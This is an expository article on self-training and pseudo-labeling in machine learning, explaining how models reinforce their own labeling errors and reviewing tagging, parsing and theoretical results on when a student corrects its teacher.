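# Confirmation bias and error reinforcement in self-training

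## How self-training works and how it comes to confirm its own errors

Self-training is a machine learning method for using unlabeled data. A model first learns from a small set of examples labeled by people. It then labels a much larger unlabeled set and trains on those labels as if they were correct. Self-training is a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones. It is attractive because photographs and sentences are easy to collect, while labeling takes people's time and, in scientific fields, experts' time.

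Some of the labels the model assigns will be wrong, and the basic procedure doesn't identify which ones. Training on the wrong labels can make the model more confident in its existing mistakes. Machine-learning researchers call this failure confirmation bias, after the psychologists' term for people's habit of favoring evidence that fits what they already believe.

Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The class with the highest probability is its answer, and that probability is its confidence. The seed data are the human-labeled examples that self-training starts with. A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns and that is then used as a training target. Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer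 Vision*, trace pseudo-labeling in deep learning to a 2013 paper by Lee, but note that self-training methods are older.

### The loop

In the standard form, which Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) set out in *Self-Training*, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the seed data.
2. Run it on the unlabeled pool and record its answers and confidence.
3. Select the answers to keep, usually those whose confidence clears a threshold. These become pseudo-labels.
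4. Train a new classifier on the seed data and the pseudo-labels together.
5. Return to step 2 with the new classifier and what remains of the pool. Stop when the pool is empty or no answer passes the selection.

The teacher is the model that assigns the pseudo-labels, and the student is the model that trains on them. In plain self-training, each round's student becomes the next round's teacher. In many deep-learning versions, a single network is both teacher and student, and it updates its pseudo-labels as it trains rather than in separate rounds.

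Amini and colleagues give a reason for step 3 beyond caution. If the teacher labeled the whole pool at once, the student would perform just as the teacher did. This assumes the student reproduces its training labels faithfully. If it smooths over some labels instead of fitting them, it can perform better or worse than the teacher.

*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) describes an early example of self-training. The task was to decide which sense an ambiguous word has in a given sentence. "Plant", for example, can mean a living thing or a factory, and the collection of texts held 7,538 unlabeled uses of it. Yarowsky chose one indicative word for each sense, "life" and "manufacturing", and labeled every use that had one of those words nearby. This gave 82 living plants and 106 factories, and left 98% of the uses unlabeled. A classifier trained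 on these few examples found further clues, such as "animal" for the living thing and "equipment" and "employee" for the factory. Yarowsky then used it to label more uses, added the confident labels to the training set, and trained the next classifier, which found more clues. By the end, clues that covered more cases, such as "plant growth" and a nearby "car", had replaced "life" and "manufacturing" at the top of the list of clues.

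Yarowsky's loop differs from the standard form of self-training by reconsidering its labels in every round. If an example's probability falls below the threshold, the example returns to the pool and can later receive the other sense. In the standard version that Amini and colleagues describe, an example leaves the pool permanently once it has a pseudo-label, so a wrong label stays in the training set until training ends.

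This difference matters little in a single round, where the teacher has trained only on the seed data and the student copies its errors at most once. From the second round on, the teacher has itself trained on wrong labels, and these affect the confidence scores used to select the next training examples. A mislabeled example can then lead to others like it, which Amini and colleagues describe as a snowball effect. But a program that revises its labels also has more chances to correct them when there are more rounds.

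### How a wrong label gains confidence

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce a loss, a measure of how badly its probabilities fit the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For an example labeled with a single class, it equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives that class. The loss is 2.30 at $p = 0.1$, 0.51 at 0.6, and 0.11 at 0.9, and it reaches zero only at $p = 1$.

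In self-training, the label comes from the classifier itself. If the classifier gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", the pseudo-label is "dog". The loss on this example is 0.51, and it falls only if the probability of "dog" rises, because the calculation doesn't use the true class. Unless training on other examples counteracts this, the classifier will label the photograph "dog" with higher confidence in the next round, and the photograph will be more likely to pass the designer's confidence threshold.

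Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, define confirmation bias, also called "noise accumulation", as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network itself predicted. They write that the model then becomes more confident in its wrong predictions and tends to resist new changes. In their image experiments, they measured this confidence directly and found that it rose steeply during training.

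Feedback separates this problem from ordinary label noise. An annotator's mistake stays the same throughout training, but the pseudo-labels and the model depend on each other. Methods built for noisy labels still help, and Kage and colleagues find them in every branch of pseudo-labeling.

A classifier's wrong labels can quickly outnumber the human labels it was trained on. If a classifier trained on 500 human-labeled images labels 10,000 more with 80% accuracy, it produces 8,000 right labels and 2,000 wrong ones, so there are four wrong labels for every human one. A random batch of 100 examples from the combined set would contain about 19 wrong labels and 5 human ones.

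How much harm this does depends partly on the weighting. If the loss is a plain sum over all 10,500 examples, pseudo-labels supply 95% of its terms, and Arazo and colleagues point out that fitting them then takes precedence over fitting the true labels. Amini and colleagues write the loss with a separate average for each group:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{seed data}} \ell \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{\text{pseudo-labels}} \ell$$

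Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of human labels and pseudo-labels, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $\gamma$ is a weight the designer chooses. (Their full formula adds a penalty that keeps the classifier simple.) With $\gamma = 1$, the 500 human labels together count five times as much as the 2,000 wrong pseudo-labels. With $\gamma = 5$, the two groups count equally. The designer can therefore offset the four-to-one ratio of wrong pseudo-labels to human labels. But no weighting can make a human label correct a wrong pseudo-label on an input that is nothing like the one the human labeled.

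### Scattered and systematic errors

Suppose the pool of 10,000 contains 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, and suppose first that the errors are scattered. One cat in five and one dog in five has the wrong label, and nothing visible distinguishes the mislabeled animals from the rest. When a classifier cannot tell a group of inputs apart, its average cross-entropy loss on them is lowest when its predicted probabilities equal the proportions of the labels in that group. The best fit for any kind of cat is therefore 80% "cat" and 20% "dog", so the top answer is always "cat". The same reasoning applies to dogs, so the student is right on the whole pool even though it learned from labels that are only 80% accurate.

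Now suppose the same 2,000 errors are systematic because the teacher labeled every long-haired cat in the pool "dog". The teacher's accuracy is still 80%. If the seed data contained only five long-haired cats, the student trains on 2,005, of which 2,000 are labeled "dog". If every label counts equally, the best fit gives "dog" a probability of 99.8% for these cats, even if the teacher was only 60% confident. The error is now hard to correct, because adding a hundred more human-labeled long-haired cats would lower that probability only to 95%. If those hundred had been added before the teacher labeled the pool, no pseudo-labels would have conflicted with them.

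The averaging in the first case works only if the student does not memorize individual images. A large neural network can memorize them, and Arazo and colleagues found that theirs fit its own wrong pseudo-labels when they trained it on pseudo-labels without further precautions.

A classifier's own errors are likely to be systematic, because it computes its answer from the input and similar inputs tend to get the same wrong answer. These errors act as scattered noise for a student model only if it relies on other features of the data or learns under different conditions. Some methods therefore use several models, in the hope, as Kage and colleagues put it, that each will fail independently. Yarowsky's task already provided some of this independence. Words usually appear near several clues to their sense, so later examples could discredit a misleading clue. Yarowsky credits this redundancy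 of language with making the loop mostly self-correcting.

### From the untaught machine to "confirmation bias"

Engineers analyzed the problem decades before it had its present name. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, compared two machines that learn to detect an unknown pattern in a noisy signal. Scudder showed that the first, which has a teacher, converges to the best possible detector. The second, "untaught" machine uses its own output in place of the teacher. It never reaches the best detector, but Scudder concluded that it performs almost as well in any practical case.

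Davisson and Schwartz (1970), in *Analysis of a decision-directed receiver with unknown priors*, analyze a receiver that can reinforce its own errors until it fails completely. The receiver sorts incoming signals into two kinds and estimates how common each kind is by counting its own decisions. A run of wrong decisions in favor of one kind makes that kind seem more common, so the receiver becomes more likely to assign further doubtful signals to it. In what Davisson and Schwartz call a runaway, the estimate reaches 0 or 1, and the receiver treats one of the two kinds as if it never occurred. The risk depends on how reliable the individual decisions are. A runaway is always possible, but it is certain below a critical signal-to-noise ratio and quite improbable even at moderate ratios.

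Yarowsky saw a milder version of this problem in text. Most early mistakes disappeared in later rounds, but some strong clues could become "entrenched" as signs of the wrong sense of a word. To correct these errors, the program searched a wider stretch of text for clues once the labels had settled, and it varied the threshold at random.

By 2003, researchers on parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence structure, had grown pessimistic about training a parser on its own output. In *CLSP WS-02 Final Report*, the record of a workshop at Johns Hopkins University, Steedman, Baker and colleagues (2003) attributed the one small gain they knew of to better word statistics from a larger training set. Beyond that, they argued, data that "merely confirms a parser's existing view" cannot help, and they expected any improvement to fade. They were arguing for their own project, in which different parsers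 label data for each other, and did not present this as an experimental finding.

The term "confirmation bias" came into deep learning through Tarvainen and Valpola's *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017). They were working on consistency training, which teaches a network to give the same answer for altered copies of one input. The network generates its own targets, so they may be wrong. If these targets are weighted too heavily, the penalty for disagreeing with them exceeds the penalty for misclassifying a labeled example, and the network stops taking in new information. Tarvainen and Valpola proposed to reduce this problem by using an averaged copy of the network as the teacher. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) describes the stalled model as one that keeps predicting the same targets. Tarvainen and Valpola emphasized that learning stops. Two years later, Arazo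 and colleagues added that the network grows more confident in its errors.

### Large gains and large losses

These warnings don't fit easily with self-training's successes. Baird and Nagy (1994), in *Self-correcting 100-font classifier*, let a character recognizer retrain itself on its own labels and tested it on 6.4 million distorted images. It improved on 95 of 100 typefaces and cut the error rate by a factor of 2.5 on average. Yarowsky's method needed no hand-labeled sentences, yet its best version averaged 96.5% accuracy over twelve ambiguous words, against 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-labeled examples. The self-trained version had the added advantage of a rule that a word tends to keep one sense throughout a document. Without the rule, the best result was 95.5%.

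Yet in the same experiments, Yarowsky's loop did badly on the word "sake", which can mean a benefit or a Japanese drink. Starting from two seed words, it scored only 59.6%, while always choosing the more common sense would have scored 82.8%. When only the seeds were changed, to words from a dictionary definition, the loop scored 95.8%. "Sake" had the fewest examples of the twelve words, 407, so its figures are the least certain, but a gap of 36 points is hard to attribute to chance.

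The quality of the starting point evidently matters, as it did for Davisson and Schwartz's receiver, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the two teachers in the cats-and-dogs example were equally accurate and their students ended up far apart. Later research on self-training has had to work out what else determines whether the loop corrects its errors or reinforces them, and how much of that anyone can find out before training.

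## Whether to self-train at all: what tagging and parsing showed

Some of the best evidence on when self-training helps comes from part-of-speech tagging and parsing, two tasks in the computer analysis of language. Between 1994 and 2008, researchers repeatedly tried to improve taggers and parsers with unlabeled text, and many of the attempts failed. Most of the later attempts started from the same hand-labeled newspaper articles, so we can compare them to see what separated the failures from the successes.

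### Re-estimating a tagger

A part-of-speech tagger assigns a grammatical category, or tag, to every word in a sentence. "Rose" is a verb in "profits rose" and a noun in "a red rose". The usual score is the percentage of words tagged correctly, which is high even for poor taggers because many words have only one possible tag. Merialdo (1994), in *Tagging English Text with a Probabilistic Model*, got 77% of words right by choosing at random among the tags a dictionary allowed for each word.

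Merialdo's tagger used two sets of probabilities: how likely each tag is after the two tags before it, and how likely each word is given its tag. Anyone with hand-tagged text can estimate both by counting. To find out whether untagged text could improve the estimates, Merialdo used a standard procedure called Baum-Welch re-estimation. Each round has three steps:

1. Use the current probabilities to compute how likely each possible tag is for every word in the untagged text.
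2. Count the tags in fractions. A word that is a noun with probability 0.7 and a verb with probability 0.3 adds 0.7 to the noun count and 0.3 to the verb count.
3. Calculate new probabilities from these counts.

This is a close relative of self-training, since the model's own output supplies the labels it trains on. But the labels are soft, meaning that each is a full set of probabilities rather than a single tag, and no threshold screens them. The hand-tagged text also has less influence than in standard self-training. In Merialdo's experiments it set the starting probabilities, and from then on the tagger learned only from its own labels for 40,186 sentences. The percentage of correct tags on separate test text changed as follows:

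| Hand-tagged sentences behind the starting model | Start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 83.0 | 86.6 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| 2,000 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| 5,000 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 95.8 | 94.8 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 95.2 |
| 40,186 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 95.2 |

Re-estimation was clearly worthwhile only when hand-tagged text was absent or very scarce. With 2,000 or 5,000 hand-tagged sentences, the first round raised accuracy but later rounds lowered it, and with 20,000 even the first round lowered it. When training started from all the hand-tagged text, ten rounds raised the number of errors from 1,365 to 2,183. Even in the top row, where re-estimation produced a large gain, the resulting tagger was less accurate than one built from 100 hand-tagged sentences without re-estimation.

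Each round of re-estimation makes the training text more probable under the model without using the correct tags, so accuracy can fall. The model can come to predict words better by using its categories in ways that no longer match a linguist's nouns and verbs. Merialdo reduced the loss of accuracy by holding constant the tag probabilities of the 1,000 most frequent words, for which the hand-tagged text gave reliable estimates. This roughly halved the number of added errors, but the tagger still got worse.

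In the same year, Elworthy (1994), in *Does Baum-Welch Re-estimation Help Taggers?*, worked out when to expect harm. Elworthy deliberately spoiled parts of a good starting model, ran ten rounds of re-estimation and found three patterns:

- Classical: accuracy rises more or less steadily.
- Early maximum: accuracy rises for two to four rounds and then falls.
- Initial maximum: accuracy is highest in the first round and falls from there.

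The starting model largely determined which pattern appeared. All twelve runs that started without good word statistics (information on which tags each word usually takes) showed the classical pattern. All six runs that started with good word statistics but no information about the order of tags had an early maximum. When the model had both, the result depended on the untagged text. Accuracy peaked in the first round when that text was the same one the model had learned from, and in the second when it was quite different.

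A steadily rising curve therefore indicated a poor starting model. In one set of runs, scored only on words with more than one possible tag, the two classical runs reached 73% and 85%, while the run with an initial maximum had 93%. Elworthy thought re-estimation probably pulls every model towards a similar level of quality, improving poor models and worsening good ones. Merialdo's figures fit this account, since models that started between 95.4% and 97.0% all finished between 94.4% and 95.2%.

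Elworthy also looked for a warning sign that would need no hand-tagged text. Neither the model's fit to the text nor the average probability of its tags correlated strongly with accuracy, and Elworthy suspected that predicting accuracy might require information from outside both the model and the text.

Clark, Curran and Osborne (2003), in *Bootstrapping POS taggers using Unlabelled Data*, avoided two possible causes of the harm. Their taggers gave each word a single tag instead of soft labels, and the hand-tagged seed sentences stayed in the training set throughout. They tested two taggers of different design, TnT and C&C, which labeled 500 new sentences per round. With only 50 seed sentences, self-training raised TnT's accuracy from 81.4% to 82.2% and left C&C's at about 73%. With 500 seed sentences, it made TnT worse and again did not improve C&C. With roughly 40,000, neither tagger's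 accuracy changed by as much as 0.1 points.

Each tagger's pseudo-labels were far more useful to the other tagger than to itself. Clark and colleagues had the two taggers label sentences for each other, an arrangement called co-training. Starting from 50 seed sentences, TnT reached 84.9% and C&C reached 84.3%. That was an eleven-point gain for C&C, which had not improved when trained on its own labels.

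### Parsers trained on their own trees

A parser works out how the words of a sentence form phrases and how the phrases fit together. In "Corporate profits rose", the first two words form a noun phrase, "rose" forms a verb phrase, and the two phrases form a sentence. The parser represents this structure as a tree. A long sentence has many possible trees, and a statistical parser returns the one it scores as most probable.

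The usual score compares the parser's phrases with those in a tree drawn by a person. Precision $P$ is the share of the parser's phrases that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the person's phrases that the parser found. The f-score combines them:

$$f = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a parser outputs ten phrases, eight of them correct, and the hand-drawn tree has twelve, precision is 80%, recall is 67% and the f-score is 73%. The hand-drawn trees in the following experiments come mainly from the Penn Treebank, which provides about 40,000 training sentences from the Wall Street Journal.

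Charniak (1997), in *Statistical Parsing with a Context-free Grammar and Word Statistics*, trained a parser on these sentences, ran it on 30 million words of unparsed Journal text, and added the statistics from its own trees to those from the hand-drawn ones. On sentences of up to 40 words, the average of precision and recall rose from 86.95% to 87.45%. Charniak attributed about 0.1 points of that to an unrelated change, which leaves a gain of about 0.4 points from a body of text some thirty times the size of the seed. Later accounts disagree about the outcome. Steedman, Osborne and colleagues (2003), in *Bootstrapping Statistical Parsers from Small Datasets*, correctly mention a modest gain, but Reichart and Rappoport (2007), in *Self-Training for Enhancement and Domain Adaptation of Statistical Parsers*, write that there was none, and Yu (2018), in the doctoral thesis *Semi-Supervised Methods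 for Out-of-Domain Dependency Parsing*, calls the attempt a failure.

Steedman and colleagues hoped self-training would help more with a small seed set, where a parser has more to learn. They trained two parsers on 500 hand-parsed sentences each. In every round, each parser analyzed 30 new sentences, kept the 20 trees it rated most probable, and retrained. After 100 rounds, the main parser's f-score had barely changed, from 74.4 to 74.3. Self-training harmed the other parser, which used a different kind of grammar.

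Co-training did better here too. When each parser learned from the other's 20 best trees, the main parser's score rose from 74.4 to 76.9. But on the sentences Steedman and colleagues used to track its progress, the score leveled off after about 80 rounds and then began to fall, probably because of errors in the added trees. Using a second parser's labels had delayed the decline but not prevented it. Co-training also helped less with a larger seed, adding only 0.4 points when the seed was 1,000 hand-parsed sentences.

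Four years later, Reichart and Rappoport made self-training work with the same type of parser, seed size and source of text. They had the parser label the whole pool at once, kept every tree, and retrained a single time. With 500 seed sentences the f-score reached 78.0, which beat even the co-trained parser. Self-training cut the number of hand-parsed sentences needed to reach an f-score of 75 from 600 to 300, and the number needed to reach 80 from 1,400 to 700.

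This is surprising, because the pseudo-labels were poor. Reichart and Rappoport put the f-score of a parser with such a small seed between 40 and 80 on this kind of text, and they did not try to remove the bad trees. To see why the earlier procedure had failed, they repeated it with a perfect filter, which kept the 20 trees per round that were actually the most accurate, and still found no improvement. When they picked the best 2,000 of 3,000 trees in one step, the gain was mediocre. They concluded that the main problem had been too few sentences. A hundred rounds of 20 sentences add up to only 2,000, while the full pool held nearly twenty times as many.

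A parser trained on only a few hundred sentences has no statistics for most of the vocabulary. It can often parse an unknown word correctly from the words around it, and retraining on that parse then gives it statistics for the word. Reichart and Rappoport found that the self-trained parser was more likely to beat the original on sentences with many words missing from the seed data. The chance rose from almost zero for sentences with very few such words to about 55% for those with 50.

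### The same parser with better labels

This left open whether self-training could help a parser that had already learned from the full Treebank. McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006), in *Effective Self-Training for Parsing*, showed that it could, with a system in two stages. A parser lists the 50 most probable trees for a sentence, and a second program, the reranker, picks one of them. The reranker cannot add trees of its own, but it weighs about 1.3 million features, including many that the parser does not use. Their experiment ran as follows:

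1. Train the parser and the reranker on the hand-parsed Journal sentences.
2. Have the parser list 50 trees for each sentence in a large set of unlabeled articles from the Los Angeles Times.
3. Make two sets of pseudo-labels from these lists, one with the parser's top tree for each sentence and one with the reranker's choice.
4. Add one set or the other to the hand-parsed sentences and train a new parser, leaving the reranker as it was.
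5. Score the new parser by itself, without the reranker's help.

Both conditions used the same sentences, candidate trees and type of parser, and differed only in the choice among the 50 trees. The original parser scored 90.3. Training on its own top trees lowered the score to 90.1 with 50,000 added sentences and to about 90.0 with 500,000 or more. Training on the reranker's choices raised the score from 90.3 to 90.7 with 50,000 sentences and to about 91.0 with the largest sets.

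The unlabeled text contributed information that neither the old parser nor the reranker had. If the new parser had only absorbed information the reranker already used, running the reranker on its lists would not have improved on the old system. McClosky and colleagues tested this with 1.75 million added sentences, counting each hand-parsed sentence five times. On the standard test section, the combined score of parser and reranker rose from 91.3 to 92.1.

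The parser also became more confident. Before self-training, its top tree was on average about 4,000 times as probable as its fiftieth, and afterward it was about 17,600 times as probable. Its accuracy improved too, so rising confidence alone does not prove confirmation bias.

### Four explanations

McClosky and colleagues could not say in 2006 why the reranker made the difference. Two years later they tested four explanations, which they published as McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2008), *When is Self-Training Effective for Parsing?*

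One explanation was that self-training starts to work once a parser is accurate enough to produce mostly good labels. If so, a weaker parser should benefit less. They trained one on a random 10% of the hand-parsed sentences (3,995) and had it label a million new ones. Its f-score rose from 85.8 to 87.7 without the reranker, and to 88.4 when the reranker chose the labels. The parser trained on the full Treebank started at 89.9 and gained nothing from its own labels, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Self-training was still no replacement for annotation, since without the reranker the million self-labeled sentences closed less than half of the gap between the two parsers.

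Another possible explanation was that self-training improved the parser's search. A parser cannot examine every possible tree, so it takes shortcuts and sometimes misses a tree that it would have rated highly. Training on more text might make such misses rarer. McClosky and colleagues took the trees that only the self-trained parser had found and added them to the original parser's list if the original parser gave them a nonzero probability. When the reranker chose from this longer list, the score rose from 91.5 to 91.7, compared with 92.0 for the self-trained system. Better search could therefore account for at most 0.2 of the 0.5-point gain.

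They then asked which of the reranker's features mattered. Some duplicate information that the parser already uses, such as which phrases tend to combine into larger ones. Others cover things the parser ignores, such as the words on either side of a phrase boundary. McClosky and colleagues trained separate rerankers on different subsets, let each one choose labels for a million sentences, and retrained the parser on the result:

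| Features available to the reranker | Number of features | f-score of the final system |
|---|---|---|
| Those that largely duplicate the parser's information | 448,349 | 90.4 |
| All except those | 885,492 | 91.1 |
| Those describing phrase boundaries | 601,578 | 91.0 |
| All except those describing boundaries | 732,263 | 91.1 |
| All | 1,333,519 | 91.3 |

A reranker that added little information to the parser's own did worst, which supports the idea that useful pseudo-labels need information the student lacks. But the comparison is confounded because each reranker also chose the final trees in the test. A weak reranker would have lowered the score even if its pseudo-labels had been as good as the others'.

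The last explanation was that the parser learns from new words or new combinations of words. The added text expanded its vocabulary from about 40,000 words to 266,000, but unknown words predicted improvement poorly, and the largest gains came in sentences that had none. New pairs of neighboring words predicted the gains much better. Self-training tended to hurt sentences with no such pair or only one, and to help those with two or more. The words in these pairs were already in the parser's vocabulary, and it could usually infer from the rest of the sentence how they fitted together. After retraining, it could apply what it had learned in sentences where the context was less helpful.

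McClosky and colleagues tested this more directly by moving parts of the self-trained parser into the original one. The part that records which words tend to depend on which others raised the score from 89.8 to 90.1, more than any other single part. The complete self-trained parser scored 90.8, so word combinations accounted for about 30% of the gain. This also helps explain why Reichart and Rappoport got a different result for unknown words. A small seed lacks many of the words the parser will encounter, while a large seed contains most of them but only a fraction of their combinations.

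### Neural parsers

Neural networks replaced these parsers in the 2010s, but self-training remained unreliable. In *Deep Contextualized Self-training for Low Resource Dependency Parsing*, Rotman and Reichart (2019) described self-training's success with deep learning as quite limited. They cited a 2018 study by Ruder and Plank in which self-training improved a neural classifier of opinions but not a neural tagger. Another study they cited from that year found that it did help neural parsers with full-sized training sets. To address this, Rotman and Reichart kept the pseudo-labels out of the last stage of training. They first trained a separate network to predict simple properties of the parser's trees, such as how far each word is from the top. They then built this network into a new parser, which they trained only on hand-labeled sentences. With small seeds, the new parser clearly outperformed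 ordinary self-training.

The larger change was that researchers found a better use for unlabeled text: pretraining, in which a network learns general properties of words from raw text, with no pseudo-labels for the task. *Revisiting Tri-training of Dependency Parsers* (Wagner and Foster, 2021) compared pretraining with tri-training, in which each of three parsers learns from sentences that the other two analyze identically. The comparison covered four languages, with about 20,000 hand-labeled words each. Pretrained word representations beat tri-training by 2 to 5 points, depending on the language. But the best parser for every language used both, so agreement between parsers still added something that pretraining did not.

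### What to ask before starting

The first consideration is the size of the seed relative to the task. TnT no longer benefited from its own labels with a seed of 500 sentences, while a parser still gained with 4,000. A practical test is to compare the model's accuracy when trained on half of the seed and on all of it. If accuracy rises steeply, the model has gaps that its own labels might fill, but more annotation may fill them faster. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, increasing the seed from 50 to 500 sentences raised TnT's accuracy from 81% to 91%, while co-training with 124,000 unlabeled sentences raised it from 81% to only 86%.

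Labeling the whole pool once is a safer default than running many rounds. The tagging results are evidence against many rounds for any model that starts out reasonably good. The parsing results are harder to interpret, because the successful single-round experiments also used far more text than the failed ones with many rounds. McClosky and colleagues presumed that repeated rounds would make a parser increasingly biased, but noted that nobody had tested this with a large seed. For those who do run more rounds, Merialdo advised checking each new model on hand-labeled text kept out of training, and stopping as soon as one does worse than the last.

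The decision to self-train also depends on whether anything besides the model's own score decides which labels it learns from. In their workshop report, Steedman and colleagues compared a parser's scores with its true accuracy on about 2,000 sentences and found only a mild relationship. Trees with a high probability were usually correct, but a low probability was little guide to whether a tree was wrong, and the measure favored short sentences. Even a perfect filter, like Reichart and Rappoport's, can only discard a wrong tree, not replace it with the right one. McClosky and colleagues' reranker could replace it, because it kept every sentence and often gave it a different tree from the one the parser preferred. On this evidence, someone with a large seed and no second source of judgment like the reranker has little reason to expect self-training to help.

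## When a student corrects its teacher's errors and when it spreads them

A student can become more accurate than the teacher that labeled its training data, as Reichart and Rappoport's parser did after training on many poor parse trees. This is possible only if the unlabeled inputs contain evidence about which labels are wrong. Theorists have identified several conditions under which the inputs contain such evidence, as well as cases in which the same training makes the errors worse.

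Most of these conditions build on the cluster assumption. Amini and colleagues explain that under this assumption, examples in the same cluster usually share a class. A class may contain several clusters, so cats can form one cluster of long-haired animals and another of short-haired ones. The assumption excludes only clusters that mix classes. No training method can make it true, because it describes the data. Amini and colleagues conclude from earlier theory that unlabeled data helps only when the distribution of the inputs is related to their classes.

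### A repaired cluster and a ruined one

Suppose a cluster contains 100 photographs of cats, so similar that the student has to predict the same label for all of them. The teacher labels 70 of them "cat" and 30 "dog". Predicting "cat" gives 30 mismatches with the teacher's labels, while predicting "dog" gives 70. Training favors fewer mismatches, so the student predicts "cat" for all 100 and corrects all 30 errors.

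In a second cluster of 100 cats, the teacher labels only 30 correctly. "Dog" now fits the labels better, so the student labels all 100 cats as dogs, including the 30 the teacher got right.

If the pool has nine clusters like the first and one like the second, overall accuracy rises from 66% to 90%, but accuracy falls from 30% to zero in that one cluster, which contains all the remaining errors. The long-haired cats in the earlier example were the extreme case, a cluster with no correct pseudo-labels.

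The student's confidence doesn't distinguish the two clusters. After one round of training with cross-entropy, the best fit is 70% confidence in both. If the student then relabels the photographs with single classes, all the labels within each cluster agree, and the best fit in the next round is 100% confidence in both. Correcting the second cluster then also takes more human labels. If every label counted equally, 41 additional human-labeled cats would have made "cat" the majority label before the first round, but it would take 101 after the relabeling.

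With more than two classes, the correct label only needs to be the most common one in its cluster, not a majority. If the 70 wrong labels in the second cluster were spread evenly over nine other classes, each class would have about eight, fewer than the 30 correct labels.

### How correct labels spread between neighbors

Photographs rarely form clusters this tight. More often, each one resembles a few others, which in turn resemble others. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that a student can still correct its teacher if these links are dense enough. Their theorem uses four definitions:

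- Neighbors: the designer chooses alterations that should not change an input's class, such as cropping an image or changing its pixels slightly. Two inputs are neighbors if some altered version of one is identical to some altered version of the other.
- Consistency: a classifier is consistent on an input if no permitted alteration changes its answer.
- Separation: the true classifier, which always gives the right class, is consistent on all but a small share $\mu$ of inputs. Neighbors from different classes are therefore rare.
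- Expansion: any small part of a class has many neighbors in comparison with its own size.

Formally, let $P_i(V)$ be the share of class $i$ that lies in a set $V$, and let $\mathcal{N}(V)$ be $V$ together with its neighbors. A class expands by a factor $\bar{c}$ if every set $V$ up to a given size satisfies

$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{\bar{c}\,P_i(V),\,1\}.$$

The theorem covers a single round in which the teacher labels everything and the student learns to match those labels while staying consistent. The teacher must be wrong on less than a third of every class. The expansion factor must exceed 3 for all sets up to the size of the teacher's error in its worst class. The student's error then satisfies

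$$\text{Err}(\text{student}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}(\text{teacher}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu,$$

where $c$ is either the expansion factor or 1 divided by the teacher's error rate in its worst class, whichever is smaller. With $\mu$ at 0.1%, the formula gives these limits:

| Teacher's average error | Error in its worst class | Expansion factor | $c$ | Limit on student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
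| 10% | 10% | 6 | 6 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 30% | 6 | 3.33 | 8.9% |

The teacher's average error is the same in the last row as in the first row, but one bad class more than doubles the limit. Greater expansion wouldn't help there, because the error in the worst class already determines $c$. As $c$ falls towards 3, the first fraction approaches 1 and the guaranteed improvement disappears.

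The proof is a counting argument. Suppose a teacher mislabels 100 of the 1,000 inputs in a class with an expansion factor of 6, and a student that is consistent everywhere also gets 30 of those 100 wrong. The 30 and their neighbors number at least 180. At most 100 of these are teacher errors, so at least 80 have correct labels. Because the student is consistent, it gives these 80 the same wrong answers as their neighbors. It then disagrees with the teacher on at least 150 labels, these 80 and the 70 errors it corrected. A student that got everything right would disagree on only 100, so training would favor that student.

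The two penalties are equal when the student keeps 20 of the teacher's errors. By the same calculation, it can add at most 20 errors of its own. The total of 40 is the 4% in the formula before the term for $\mu$.

The argument fails when the teacher's errors fill a whole neighborhood. If the 100 mislabeled inputs are neighbors only of each other, there are no correctly labeled neighbors to count. The student can copy all 100 errors without penalty, but correcting them would mean disagreeing with 100 labels. The theorem rules out this case by assuming expansion, which an isolated group of 100 violates because its neighborhood does not contain 600 inputs.

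The limit is a worst case and can be far from what happens. For a class like the repaired cluster, where every input is a neighbor of every other, it allows an error of 26%, but the student makes no errors at all. Nor is disagreement with the teacher a sign of improvement in itself, because the student that ruined the second cluster disagreed with 30 correct labels. (In a different setting, where a strong model learns from a weaker one, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the gain is at least as large as the disagreement.)

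### Looking for expansion in images

Consistency is easy to test on a sample of alterations because the test requires only the student's answers. Expansion is much harder to test because it concerns all the inputs that could occur, and the images in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbors. Testing it would also require the true classes of the unlabeled inputs.

Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by using BigGAN, a program that generates images of a requested class, to search for neighbors outside any fixed collection. They trained a classifier on 1,000 generated images from each of ten broad classes, such as dogs, trucks and fruit, and it reached 93.7% accuracy. They then searched near each of a further set of images for a very similar image that the classifier got wrong, and found one for 20% of them. The classifier got 6.3% of all images wrong, so the neighborhood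 of its errors was about 3.2 times as large as the set of errors.

That figure is barely above the required 3, and it covers only one set, while the theorem requires every small set to expand. A small isolated group could exist without affecting the figure. Still, the student behaved as the theory predicts. After self-training on 10,000 new images per class with a penalty for inconsistency, accuracy rose to 95.7%, and the student was more likely to correct an error if it lay close to a correctly classified image.

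Wei and colleagues also measured how much a penalty for inconsistency adds to pseudo-labeling on six pairs of existing image collections, with labels for one collection in each pair and pseudo-labels for the other. Pseudo-labels alone raised accuracy on the second collection by 2.5 to 7.9 points, and the penalty raised it by a further 0.3 to 19.1 points. These are the best accuracies reached during single training runs, so someone without labels for deciding when to stop might do worse.

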